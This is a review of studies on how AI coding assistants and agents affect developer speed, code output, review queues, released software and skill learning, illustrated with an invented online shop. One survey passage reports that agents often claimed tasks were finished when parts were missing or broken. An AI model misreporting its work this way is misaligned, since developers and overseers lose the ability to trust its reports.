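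Outside its trials, METR has also surveyed technical workers and studied transcripts of AI use. In its May 2026 survey of 349 workers, the median estimates were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, though METR warns that there are reasons to doubt figures this large. It also examined 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from its own technical staff to see whether they could provide an upper limit on the time saved. Transcripts record what the agent did, but someone has to estimate how long a person would have taken without it.

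Even a perfect estimate of the time saved on old tasks would miss part of the effect, because people take on different work when they have an agent. Suppose the shop's developer spends two hours with an agent building a sales dashboard that would have taken 20 hours by hand. Saying that the agent saved 18 hours would be misleading if nobody would have built the dashboard without it. The dashboard might be very useful, or the shop might never look at it. METR now distinguishes between gains on old tasks, gains on new tasks and gains in value, which can differ substantially. Other researchers measure output instead of time. In company experiments, Cui and colleagues found a 26% increase in output, but developers can also raise a count of pull requests by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

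Agents can still fail to save time in particular workplaces. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes a very small comparison at a robotics company, published in October. On the first of two days, two developers tried each of six tasks with an agent and two tried it without. The developers with the agent took at least as long as the others on every task. On one 30-minute task, both developers with the agent ran out of time, while the two without AI finished in 14 and 26 minutes. The comparison had too few people to support a general estimate. A manager who wants to know whether agents save a particular team time would do better to run a small trial on that team's code than to rely on either the 19% slowdown or the 1.8-fold speed-up. The manager should list the tasks before anyone knows which ones will be done with AI.

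## Records from repositories and firms: how much more software is finished

Trials measure how long developers take on tasks chosen in advance, so they can't show what developers do with the hours they save. Researchers look for that in records, such as the history of changes in a repository, a company's list of finished issues or the number of new apps in a store. Records cover far more people than any trial, often for years. But discussions of them often treat four separate questions as one. Here are invented answers to those questions for the online shop, a year after its developers started using agents.

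| Question | Answer for the shop |
|---|---|
| What share of the code does AI write? | 70% of new lines |
| How much more code is there? | Twice as many new lines a week |
| How many tasks do agents finish alone? | Four of every ten they get |
| How much more software reaches customers? | Five new features a month instead of four |

All four answers can be true at once. The extra code might include tests, an unused dashboard and three attempts at the gift-message field, and customers would notice only the fifth feature.

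### What share of the code AI writes

Atlassian, which makes the issue tracker Jira, gives a second-hand figure of nearly 30% for the share of code written by AI in *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC*. Demirer and colleagues counted only the commits on public GitHub repositories that Claude Code had signed or written. By early 2026 these made up more than 5% of the total. The true share for all tools must be higher, because developers also use other agents and often commit an agent's work under their own names.

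These shares of AI-written code depend on whether researchers count lines, commits or, say, Python functions. They also don't show whether developers produce more code. If a developer who used to write 100 lines a day now has an agent write 50 of them and writes only the other 50, AI writes half the code but the total is unchanged.

### A comparison with the year before

Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub to measure how much more they produce with AI coding tools. They identified Copilot use from Microsoft's confidential usage records, and use of other tools from traces in public repositories, such as a developer's first change to a CLAUDE.md file or first pull request from a branch whose name begins with `codex/`.

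They paired each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier. For example, someone who started using Claude Code in June 2025 was matched with a developer whose record starts in June 2024. By 2025 so many people used AI privately that a comparison group from the same year would have included some of them. Developers who had avoided AI might also have been less active for other reasons, which would have made the tools look better than they were.

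Demirer and colleagues measured each developer's weekly output relative to their own average in the 11 weeks before adoption. The table shows the gains over the matched developers 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column adds the gains from the three generations of tools, assuming that people who use a newer tool keep using the older ones.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Sync agents | Async agents | All three |
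|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not reported | +30% |

The cumulative gain in commits is about 40% with autocomplete, 140% with sync agents added, and 180% with async agents added too. The gains mostly shrink from one row to the next. The main exception is that async agents raise pull requests more than commits, which makes sense because they open pull requests themselves.

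The 30% figure for releases includes no separate contribution from async agents, because they can't publish releases themselves. If code from async agents helped people release more, that gain is probably already in the figure for sync agents, because that group includes developers who used both kinds.

The gain in releases also varied by product. It was 29% for Claude Code but close to zero for Copilot's sync agent and for Codex, even though Codex users made 94% more commits by hand or with a sync agent. These differences may be due to the developers as much as the tools, because different kinds of developers adopted each product.

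### How far to trust the gains

To check how much of the gain came from developers adopting tools during busy periods, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI, GitHub Pro (a paid subscription) and Docker (which packages a program to run the same way on different computers). Users of both products had a burst of activity that soon faded. In the long run, Docker users made 23% more commits than their matches, and GitHub Pro subscribers made 14% more, which the researchers treat as no lasting effect.

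Even if the 23% were entirely due to busy people adopting Docker, most of the 109% gain in commits from sync agents would remain. But the gain in releases is only 20%, so even a small bias would matter there. Demirer and colleagues report that the two products without AI had much smaller effects at every stage. Still, releases rose gradually after adoption. That is expected, since shipping software takes time, but a gradual rise is harder than a clear jump to separate from other changes in those months.

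The percentages also overstate the increase in total output, because they average each developer's own gain. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. In the data, the least active quarter of developers averaged 0.4 commits a week before adoption and gained 217% from sync agents, while the most active quarter averaged 20.7 and gained 62%. Weighting all four quarters by their earlier activity gives a rise of roughly 70% in total commits, well below 109%.

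If agents write wordy code, that could explain part of the huge rise in lines, but not the rise in commits or pull requests. The average number of lines per commit didn't fall, which suggests that developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller commits.

Releases have the opposite problem because they have no fixed size. A team that publishes an update every Friday makes one release a week whether the update contains five changes or fifteen. Some of the shrinkage from commits to releases could therefore come from teams putting more into each release without releasing more often.

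The data come from people who adopted agents in 2025 and mostly used models that are now several generations old. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain in commits rose sharply after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Early autocomplete users showed no such rise in 2022, when Copilot's model stayed the same. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models drove the growth more than practice did, so the gains in commits are probably larger with today's agents.

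### Why more code brings only a little more software

The weak-link hypothesis in economics is that the slowest stage limits the whole process. Demirer and colleagues turn it into a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as checking, coordination and design.

An invented example with a single stage shows how it works. Let X be the amount of code and H the human effort that goes into turning it into working software. Both start at 1. If they are equally important, output is:

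Y = (0.5 × X⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 comes from the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, and (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. An elasticity this low means code is a poor replacement for human effort. If the elasticity were zero, output would equal the smaller input.

| Code (X) | Human effort (H) | Output (Y) |
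|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.8 | 1 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.59 |

If the shop's agents raise the amount of code to 2.8 times its old level (the measured rise in commits) and nobody spends more effort on the rest of the work, output rises by 24%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, because X⁻³ is already close to zero when X is 2.8.

The full model repeats this calculation at each stage from lines of code to releases. Demirer and colleagues chose its settings using only the results for autocomplete, which helps only with writing lines. The best fit gives the previous stage's output a weight of 0.75 and human effort 0.25. With those weights, the 228% rise in lines leads to the following gains at later stages.

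| Stage | Gain in the model | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 54% | 51% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 11% |
| Projects | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% |

On these values, unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%. Sync agents raised them by 20%, so if the model is roughly right, the agents must help with more than writing lines. Demirer and colleagues conclude the same because files, commits and pull requests also rose by more than extra lines alone would produce. The gap between code written and software released could narrow as agents take over more of the later stages.

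Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylized, and a model with two adjustable numbers can fit five results without accurately describing how software gets made. Their model uses the same weights at every stage, although reviewing a pull request and preparing a release are different jobs. It also holds human effort fixed. If the shop's developers put some of the time they save into reviewing and testing, raising human effort by 30%, output rises by 59% instead of 24% (last row of the first table).

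### More apps without more use

A release still doesn't mean that anybody uses the software. Demirer and colleagues therefore counted new products in four marketplaces.

| Marketplace | New products a month before the rise | New products a month in spring or mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | About 100,000 |
| Google Play | About 42,000 (January 2025, after a long decline) | About 60,000 |
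| Chrome Web Store | About 5,000 (2023) | About 13,000 |
| SourceForge | No acceleration | No acceleration |

The timing suggests that agents caused much of the increase, at least on Apple's store, where it sped up in 2025 and 2026. Chrome's numbers started rising in 2024, before agents were common. Browser extensions are fairly simple programs, so autocomplete and chatbots may have been enough to cause that earlier rise.

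The total number of ratings or downloads that each month's new products received in their first three months stayed flat on Apple's and Google's phone stores and fell on Chrome's store, where it had already been falling. A larger share of new products also went almost unnoticed. On Apple's store, the share with fewer than 10 ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. On Chrome's, the share with fewer than 10 downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

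Many of the new apps may be poor, or they may be good but people have no more time to look for apps than before. Demirer and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart, and they had barely a year of data from the period when agents were available.

They do rule out a third possibility, that people are finding apps that suit them better without using more apps overall. They base this on the growing share of apps with almost no users, which isn't enough evidence. If monthly releases doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 while the share with at least 10 ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number of apps with at least a small audience would still rise from 8,400 to 11,200.

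App stores also leave out most of the software that firms write for themselves. If an agent helps the online shop build a better stock-control system, the program never appears in a store, and the repository is private. Demirer and colleagues checked their method against GitHub's internal data for November 2025. The public traces they used had identified only 24% of the people who used Copilot's async agent, although they captured 73% of those people's use of it.

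### Finished work in 718 firms

Company records fill part of this gap. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The data cover about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, and combine code changes with calendars, records of AI use and Jira issues.

The firms adopted AI at different times, so early adopters can be compared with later ones. Suppose two firms each submit 100 pull requests a week. The first gets agents in March, while the second spends another six months on security checks and legal approval. By summer, the first submits 128 a week and the second 105. The second firm's increase of five is an estimate of how much the first would have grown without agents, so the estimated effect is 23. This method, called staggered difference-in-differences, works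 if the firms' output would have changed by similar amounts without agents. Chen and Stratton argue that approval times vary for reasons that have little to do with a firm's growth. That's plausible, but a firm that rushes to adopt agents may also be changing other things.

| Output | After adopting assistants | After adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12%, not significant | +30% |
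| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%, not significant | +23% |
| Finished Jira issues | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant |
| Finished epics (whole features or projects) | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant |

The gains in code are much smaller than on public GitHub, partly because this comparison counts a whole firm as an adopter even if many of its developers rarely use the tools.

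For agents, the data rule out a rise of more than 12% in finished work. A true gain of 5% or 10% is still possible and would be valuable to a large company. But finished work clearly didn't rise as much as code, which rose 30%.

Firms might have started putting more work into each issue, which would hide a real gain. Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would take to resolve an issue, and found that the average predicted time didn't change after adoption.

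Counting issues can also make poor work look productive. If an agent adds gift messages to the shop and breaks the refund page, Jira may record two finished issues, one for the feature and one for the repair. A firm with worse code could therefore close more issues. The records don't show whether customers liked the feature or how soon someone will have to rewrite the code.

The study found no significant effect on jobs either. After a firm adopted agents, its total employment fell by at most 2.9% and its engineering employment by at most 13.8%, so the study doesn't rule out a serious loss of engineering jobs.

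### The queue for review

Chen and Stratton attribute the missing output mainly to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, more changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments.

A small increase in submissions can cause a long delay if reviewers are already busy. Suppose the shop's developers submit 35 changes a week and its reviewers can handle 40. Agents raise submissions by 23%, to 43, so the backlog grows by three changes a week and reaches 30 after ten weeks. The shop now merges 40 changes a week, 14% more than before. If the agents' code also takes longer to check, and reviewers get through only 37 changes a week, merges rise by only 6%.

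More revisions could mean that the code got worse, as the rejected pull requests in METR's maintainer study would suggest, or that reviewers became more careful with code they suspected an agent had written. When Jellyfish described an earlier version of the study, which covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, it wrote that code quality didn't seem to be suffering. But the August version found longer reviews, which suggests that quality, or at least confidence in it, had become a problem with agents.

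Open-source projects show nearly the opposite pattern. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents began to contribute. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but they changed in the same way among a control group of 228 developers from repositories without agent activity. Awan therefore attributes the change to wider trends in software development. A simple before-and-after study would probably have attributed it to carelessness caused by AI.

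This is a useful warning for any firm that compares its reviews before and after buying an agent. It doesn't rule out AI as a cause, though, because developers in the control group may have used AI that left no trace. Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by taking their comparison from a year earlier. If both groups had started to skim pull requests because AI had written so much of the code, the comparison would show no effect.

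Awan found that pull request descriptions became 77% longer after agents arrived, the one large change that the control group lacked. Testing also improved a little, and coding effort stayed about the same. Longer descriptions may help reviewers, but they are weak evidence that developers put more effort into explaining their work, because agents can write them very easily.

Awan found that agents had no separate effect on reviews, and Chen and Stratton found that they did in a different setting, so the two results are compatible. A company usually needs an employee to approve each change, and changes pile up when that person is busy. Open-source maintainers can ignore a pull request or merge it with little review. For a company, the evidence from 718 firms is the better guide.

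### Tasks that agents finish alone

AI laboratories have also published figures on how often their own agents succeed. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how coding agents had affected the company's research. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents finished an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

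Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed on 75% of tasks writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Monitoring mostly means noticing that something has gone wrong, whereas inference code has to be correct, run very fast and fit a large existing system.

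These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and the mix of tasks changed between March and October. A change in the mix can raise the average by itself. Suppose agents always succeed on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference tasks. If a lab first delegates one monitoring task for every four inference tasks, the overall success rate is 36%. If it later delegates three monitoring tasks for every two inference tasks, the rate is 57%, although the agents are no better. The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI's researchers may simply have learned what to delegate, though the company's models also improved a great deal in those months.

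A 46% success rate doesn't mean a 46% saving in time, because someone has to write the instructions and check the results. Suppose ten tasks would each take three hours by hand, each takes half an hour to delegate and check, and a failed attempt is worthless.

| Success rate | Hours of work finished by agents | Hours spent delegating and checking | Net hours saved out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 23.7 | 5 | 18.7 |
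| 46% | 13.8 | 5 | 8.8 |
| 25% | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

If checking is harder and the overhead is an hour per task, delegating the work with a 25% success rate loses two and a half hours. The real losses would often be smaller, because a partly finished attempt may still be useful.

Human help during a task raises the success rate but takes more of people's time. In OpenAI's September figures, reported by Fortune (2026), more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Agents are also expensive. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's usage would have cost $2,400 a day in October, and the heaviest users' up to $23,000.

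Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, "led" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and some of the ratings come from Claude. Anthropic's figure is a share of all the work, weighted by how long people would take to do it, so it isn't comparable with OpenAI's 46%, which is a success rate among delegated tasks.

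### Days with more than 24 hours of work

Epoch AI looked at what OpenAI's engineers had finished rather than what they had delegated. It had three language models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need, without AI, to write each merged change by 41 core contributors to the public Codex repository. It divided the middle estimate among the days the contributor had worked on the change, then added up each person's hours for each day.

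| Quarter | Contributor-days with merged work | At least 12 hours of work | At least 24 hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July to September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October to December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January to March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April to June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The first and last quarters are incomplete. The starting figure of 2% is only two days out of 101, so the rise from about three such days in the summer of 2025 to about 69 in the spring of 2026 is stronger evidence of a change. On those days, a person produced more than anyone could have written by hand in 24 hours. On three out of four days in the last quarter, though, the estimate was below 12 hours.

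The three models ranked the changes by size in much the same order, but their estimates of how long the changes would take differed more. For a typical change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. The days on which the work was done are also uncertain, because Epoch AI inferred them from commit dates. If someone worked on a change for a week and committed it all on Friday, the whole week's work would count as Friday's.

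The estimates are also an upper limit on time saved, as Epoch AI emphasizes. Without AI, the engineers would have built less or built it differently, just as the shop's developer might never have built the sales dashboard. The method provides little information about the value of the work, and the engineers are an especially favorable group to study because they build the agent themselves.

### What developers say they save

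Developers' own estimates of the time AI saves them, however, have fallen. In Atlassian's 2025 survey of 3,500 developers and managers in six countries, 68% of developers said AI saved them at least ten hours a week. In the 2026 survey, only 26% did, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Only 28% said their work had noticeably less friction than before AI. Engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers on managing and correcting AI output, which fits the evidence that work is piling up at the checking stage.

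It would be surprising if AI really saved developers less time in 2026, when agents could do much more. Respondents may have overestimated the savings in 2025, when the tools were new, or they may now be comparing this year's agents with last year's instead of with working by hand. A change in who answered the survey could also explain part of the drop. METR's first trial showed that developers can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster, so neither 68% nor 26% is a safe basis for a budget.

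Atlassian also found that developers spend only 16% of their time writing code, or about six and a half hours of a 40-hour week (SiliconANGLE, *Devs are spending only 16% of their time coding*, 2026). This suggests that the earlier answers were too high. The share could have been higher in 2025, since AI may already have reduced it. But at 16%, even a tool that wrote all the code instantly would save less than ten hours, and the rest would have to come from meetings, planning, searching for information, testing or review.

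## Experienced and novice developers: who gains and who learns

An average gain or loss in productivity can hide large differences between developers. Some studies find that AI coding tools help junior developers most, while others find the largest benefit among senior developers. The studies are hard to compare because they tested different tools and defined "experienced" differently.

### Four meanings of "experienced"

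Suppose the online shop has two developers, Ana and Ben.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Years of programming | 20 | 3 |
| Time at the shop | Two weeks | Three years |
| Knowledge of the cart code | None | Wrote most of it |
| Practice with coding agents | A few hours | Every day for a year |

Ana has programmed for longer, but Ben is more experienced in every other respect, so they would catch different mistakes. If an agent writes a second rounding function, Ben will probably notice, because he knows that `normalize_amount` exists. Ana is more likely to notice that the new checkout code lets two customers buy the last box of chocolates at the same moment, because she has seen that kind of bug at other companies.

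The developers in METR's 2025 trial had deep experience with their own projects, and AI slowed them down. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* suggests that practice with AI tools may help, though it had only four participants, who were professional developers but mostly beginners with agents. The three who used AI at least occasionally finished one task each with the agent, and the one who rarely or never used it finished none. None of the four gave the agent reference code from the project. They also asked it to make changes as small as adding or removing a comma, so it repeatedly regenerated large parts of the code.

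Some researchers use job level or recent output instead, which are rougher measures. A senior manager who writes code twice a month looks like a beginner if you count commits.

### New hires and early Copilot

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) measures developers' experience by job level and time at the firm. It analyzes experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies ran them in 2022 and 2023 to decide whether to adopt Copilot, which was then an autocomplete tool. Microsoft and Accenture gave randomly chosen developers access several months before everyone else. The manufacturer gave all its developers access within about two months, in random order.

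At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminder emails in February 2023 raised this to 42.5%. Since many developers ignored the offer, comparing everyone who got it with everyone who didn't would understate the effect of using Copilot. But comparing users with non-users would lose the benefit of randomisation, because developers chose whether to sign up.

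Cui and colleagues used a method called instrumental variables to get around this. Suppose developers who are offered Copilot submit 10% more pull requests than the others, and 40% of those offered it use it. If the offer made no difference to those who didn't use Copilot, the users must have submitted 10 / 0.4 = 25% more. But dividing by 0.4 also multiplies any random error by 2.5.

The table shows the estimated effect of using Copilot on weekly pull requests. The intervals are approximate and based on the published standard errors.

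| Company | Change in pull requests | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | +27% | +2% to +53% |
| Accenture | +18% | −19% to +55% |
| Electronics manufacturer | +54% | −30% to +138% |
| All three combined | +26% | +6% to +46% |

Accenture abandoned another experiment after a layoff affected 42% of the participants. Including it, with an assumption about who used Copilot, lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

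Only Microsoft's data included developers' hire dates and job levels. Developers with below-median tenure were more likely to adopt Copilot (82% compared with 72%). The gains also seemed to come mainly from recent hires and people in junior roles, though Cui and colleagues call this evidence "suggestive". The experiment's estimates were already imprecise, and splitting the developers into groups makes them more so.

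A recent hire isn't necessarily a novice. Ana has programmed for 20 years and would still count as a recent hire. So early Copilot may have helped people who were new to programming, people who were new to Microsoft's code, or both. Peng and colleagues also thought the varied effects in their Copilot trial showed promise for people moving into software careers. Both results concern autocomplete and don't show who gains most from agents.

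### AI-written code on GitHub

Daniotti et al. (2026), writing in the journal *Science*, found nearly the opposite pattern when they measured experience by how long a developer had been active on GitHub. Developers seldom label the code that AI wrote for them, so the researchers trained a classifier to recognize it:

1. They collected Python functions that people had certainly written, mostly from 2018, before capable AI models were available.
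2. They had one language model describe each function in English and a second model write a new function from the description. This gave them human and AI versions of code that did the same job.
3. They trained the classifier to tell the two apart. Given a random function of each kind, it rates the AI-written one as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time.
4. They ran it on 5 million functions from more than 30 million commits, made by 160,097 developers in six countries between 2019 and 2024.

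By the end of 2024, AI was writing an estimated 29% of new Python functions in the United States, compared with 24% in France and 12% in China. American developers who had just joined GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, and the most experienced used it for 27%.

Daniotti et al. estimated the effect on output by comparing each developer's commits in different quarters. Going from no AI-written code to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits overall and 6.2% more among senior developers. Senior developers also used more new combinations of libraries, which suggests they were moving into unfamiliar kinds of work. Early-career developers had no statistically significant gain on either measure.

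Daniotti says in the Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code* that "beginners hardly benefit at all," but the evidence doesn't rule out a modest gain. The study also didn't measure code quality, so a beginner who wrote better code but made the same number of commits would show no gain.

Comparing each developer with themselves over time rules out fixed differences in talent, but not the effect of busy periods, when people may both make more commits and use more AI. The study also measures experience by time on GitHub, so it would treat a developer who had written private code for 20 years and joined GitHub last month as a newcomer.

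### Who accepts an agent's work

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied Cursor's agent and measured experience in years of work. The RDEL newsletter issue *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* summarizes the results. After the agent became Cursor's default way of generating code, 24 organizations that used Cursor merged 39% more changes a week, relative to eight that didn't have it. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not change significantly over the next six months.

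The more experienced developers accepted the agent's code more often. An additional 6.6 years of work experience was associated with a 6% higher acceptance rate, and a difference remained after Sarkar controlled for role, sector and seniority. With autocomplete, the less experienced developers accepted more.

According to LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, nearly two-thirds of first messages asked the agent to write code. Experienced developers were also more likely to start by asking it to explain an error, interpret existing code or draw up a plan. Starting this way could help someone like Ana a lot. If she asks how the shop rounds prices before she asks for a cart function, the agent may lead her to `money.py` and `invoice.py`, and she can correct any misunderstanding before it writes code.

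Acceptance rates don't show whether the code was right, for agents or for autocomplete. Experienced developers may give clearer instructions or choose more suitable tasks, but they may also check less carefully. The steady reversal rate is somewhat reassuring, although it is an average across whole organizations. The 39% increase in merges is also an organization-wide average, so it doesn't show whether senior or junior developers produced the extra merges.

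### Do agents reward judgment?

These results suggest that who benefits depends on what the tool supplies. Autocomplete supplies syntax, the rules for writing valid code, which novices often don't know. An agent supplies a whole change, so the developer needs to be able to specify the work and judge the result. Novices would then gain most from autocomplete, and experienced developers from agents.

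The reversal between Cursor's autocomplete and its agent supports this. Developers also say an agent's work is hard to judge. In the survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 59% of agent users found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they hadn't written, and 57% found it similarly demanding to be unsure whether the output was correct and complete. For 41%, agents often reported a task as finished when parts were missing or broken.

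But in Daniotti et al.'s data, which end in 2024, before agents were common, the gains still went to senior developers. It's plausible that chatbots already rewarded judgment because they wrote whole functions, but then a simple contrast between autocomplete and agents no longer explains the results.

Demirer and colleagues found that less active developers had larger percentage gains in commits. This is only weak evidence against the view that agents mainly reward expertise, because low activity is a poor sign of inexperience and the pattern reverses in absolute terms. The most active quarter of developers gained about 13 extra commits a week from sync agents, while the least active gained fewer than one.

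METR's first trial also fits the explanation poorly, because its participants were unusually well qualified to judge code in their own projects and their tools could already work as agents.

Part of the conflict disappears if we separate how well people use an agent from how much they gain from it. Suppose Ana and Ben each have to add discount codes to the cart. The times in this example are invented, and the time with an agent includes instructing it and checking and fixing its work.

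| Developer | Minutes by hand | Minutes with an agent | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, who wrote the cart code | 40 | 30 | 25% |
| Ana, who has never seen it | 120 | 60 | 50% |

Ben uses the agent better and finishes in half the time Ana needs, but Ana saves more time because the job would have taken her so long by hand. If Ben instead needed 48 minutes with the agent, he would take 20% longer than by hand, roughly the slowdown in METR's trial, and would still finish before Ana.

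Sarkar's acceptance rates come closer to measuring how well people use the agent, while Cui and colleagues estimated how much people gain. Experienced developers could therefore be better at using agents without gaining more from them. Judgment very likely helps people work with agents, but these studies don't establish that experienced developers gain more, because none of them randomly assigned an agent and then compared the gains of people with many and few years of programming.

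### Learning an unfamiliar library

If judgment matters, novices need a way to acquire it, and AI may interfere with that. Shen and Tamkin tested this in a randomised trial with 52 developers, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Anthropic, January 2026). All the developers had used Python at least weekly for more than a year, but none knew Trio, a Python library for programs that do other work while they wait for something, such as a reply from a server.

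Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, although just over half had been coding for at least seven years. All of them were new to Trio, which matters more for this trial than their general coding experience.

Participants had 35 minutes to write two features with Trio. Half of them had a chat assistant that could see their code and would produce the right answer if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. They knew the quiz was coming, but the researchers had also told them to work as fast as they could.

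The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the others in about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the quiz, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. That gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the higher score, though people often describe it as a 17% drop. It was largest on questions about debugging, the skill a developer needs when an agent's code fails. Participants without AI ran into more errors, and Anthropic suspects that they learned from fixing them.

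AI saved so little time partly because participants spent time talking to the assistant. Some spent up to 11 minutes writing as many as 15 questions.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 members of the AI group by how they used the assistant.

| How they used AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
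| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The 12 people who used AI in the first three ways averaged about 33%, and the 12 who used it in the last three averaged about 69%, slightly above the group without AI. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better prepared to begin with, so the gap doesn't prove that asking for explanations removes the harm. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) also notes that the trial shows AI lowered the average score, but only describes the differences between ways of using it. The best score, 86%, comes from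 just two people.

The paper doesn't prove that AI makes people "slower and dumber", as some readers thought, and the engineer Sean Goedecke questions that reading in *How does AI impact skill formation?*. The trial involved one short task followed immediately by a quiz, so it can't show what participants would remember a month later. Participants also used a chat assistant, not an agent. An agent would make it easier to hand over the whole task, so people might learn even less, but the trial didn't test that. Everyone was learning something new, so the small difference in time is weak evidence about work that developers already know how to do.

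### Failing to learn and forgetting

Experiments outside programming have found similar results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with about 1,000 high-school students, in which a basic GPT-4 tutor raised scores on mathematics practice by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period when some of them could ask AI for help. Score rates improved by 1.95 for those without AI, 1.66 for those offered help at a high price, and 1.32 for those offered it at a low price. We would expect this pattern if easy help reduced learning, but the evidence is weak because the gap between cheap help and no help passed only a lenient statistical test.

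All three experiments concern people who fail to gain a skill. None of them tested whether experienced developers lose skills they already have after delegating work for a year or two. That is a reasonable worry, especially for debugging, which takes practice. But someone who learned to debug by hand before using an agent may forget slowly, or recover quickly when the agent fails. The evidence so far gives more reason to worry about beginners.

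A cautious firm could still have a new developer explain each of an agent's changes before merging it, or fix the occasional bug by hand. Nobody has shown how much skill this would preserve, but it would take fairly little time.

### Work that was out of reach before

Experienced developers become novices again whenever they take on unfamiliar work, and AI seems to make this happen more often. Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, asked developers at Microsoft whether AI let them do anything at work they couldn't do before. They analyzed 331 answers. About 23% of the respondents had worked in the industry for five years or less, and 24% for more than 20.

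| What the answer described | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Doing familiar work faster | 45% |
| Doing work that needed skills, knowledge or capacity they lacked | 24% |
| Doing work they could have done but had never started | 13% |
| New work that exists because of AI, such as directing agents | 12% |
| Nothing specific | 6% |

One developer had been limited to the back end, the part of a system that users don't see, and could now work on the whole system. Another had never had time to learn React, a popular tool for building web pages, and could now contribute to the front end. A third reported getting started on an unfamiliar project within 30 minutes instead of several days.

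Studies of speed miss much of the benefit when people use AI for work they otherwise wouldn't do, as with the shop's sales dashboard. One participant spent an hour having AI write a script that updated web pages. Doing the updates by hand would have taken 80 hours, and writing the script without AI perhaps 30, so without AI the participant would never have made the updates.

The survey can't show how common such gains are among developers in general. Choudhuri and colleagues invited 4,000 people and got 355 replies, and the question was optional. Of those in the analysis, 89% said that AI helped them a lot or quite a bit. The answers describe what people believe, and nobody checked the quality of the new work. Language models did much of the sorting into categories, although a researcher who independently sorted 50 of the answers mostly chose the same categories.

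Developers can do unfamiliar work with AI without learning how to do it. Choudhuri and colleagues warn that developers could become "hollow orchestrators", who approve work they can no longer judge. This is an interpretation rather than a survey finding, but the quiz scores in Anthropic's trial make it plausible. A back-end developer with 20 years' experience who delegates a React page is in much the same position as the participants who delegated their Trio code.

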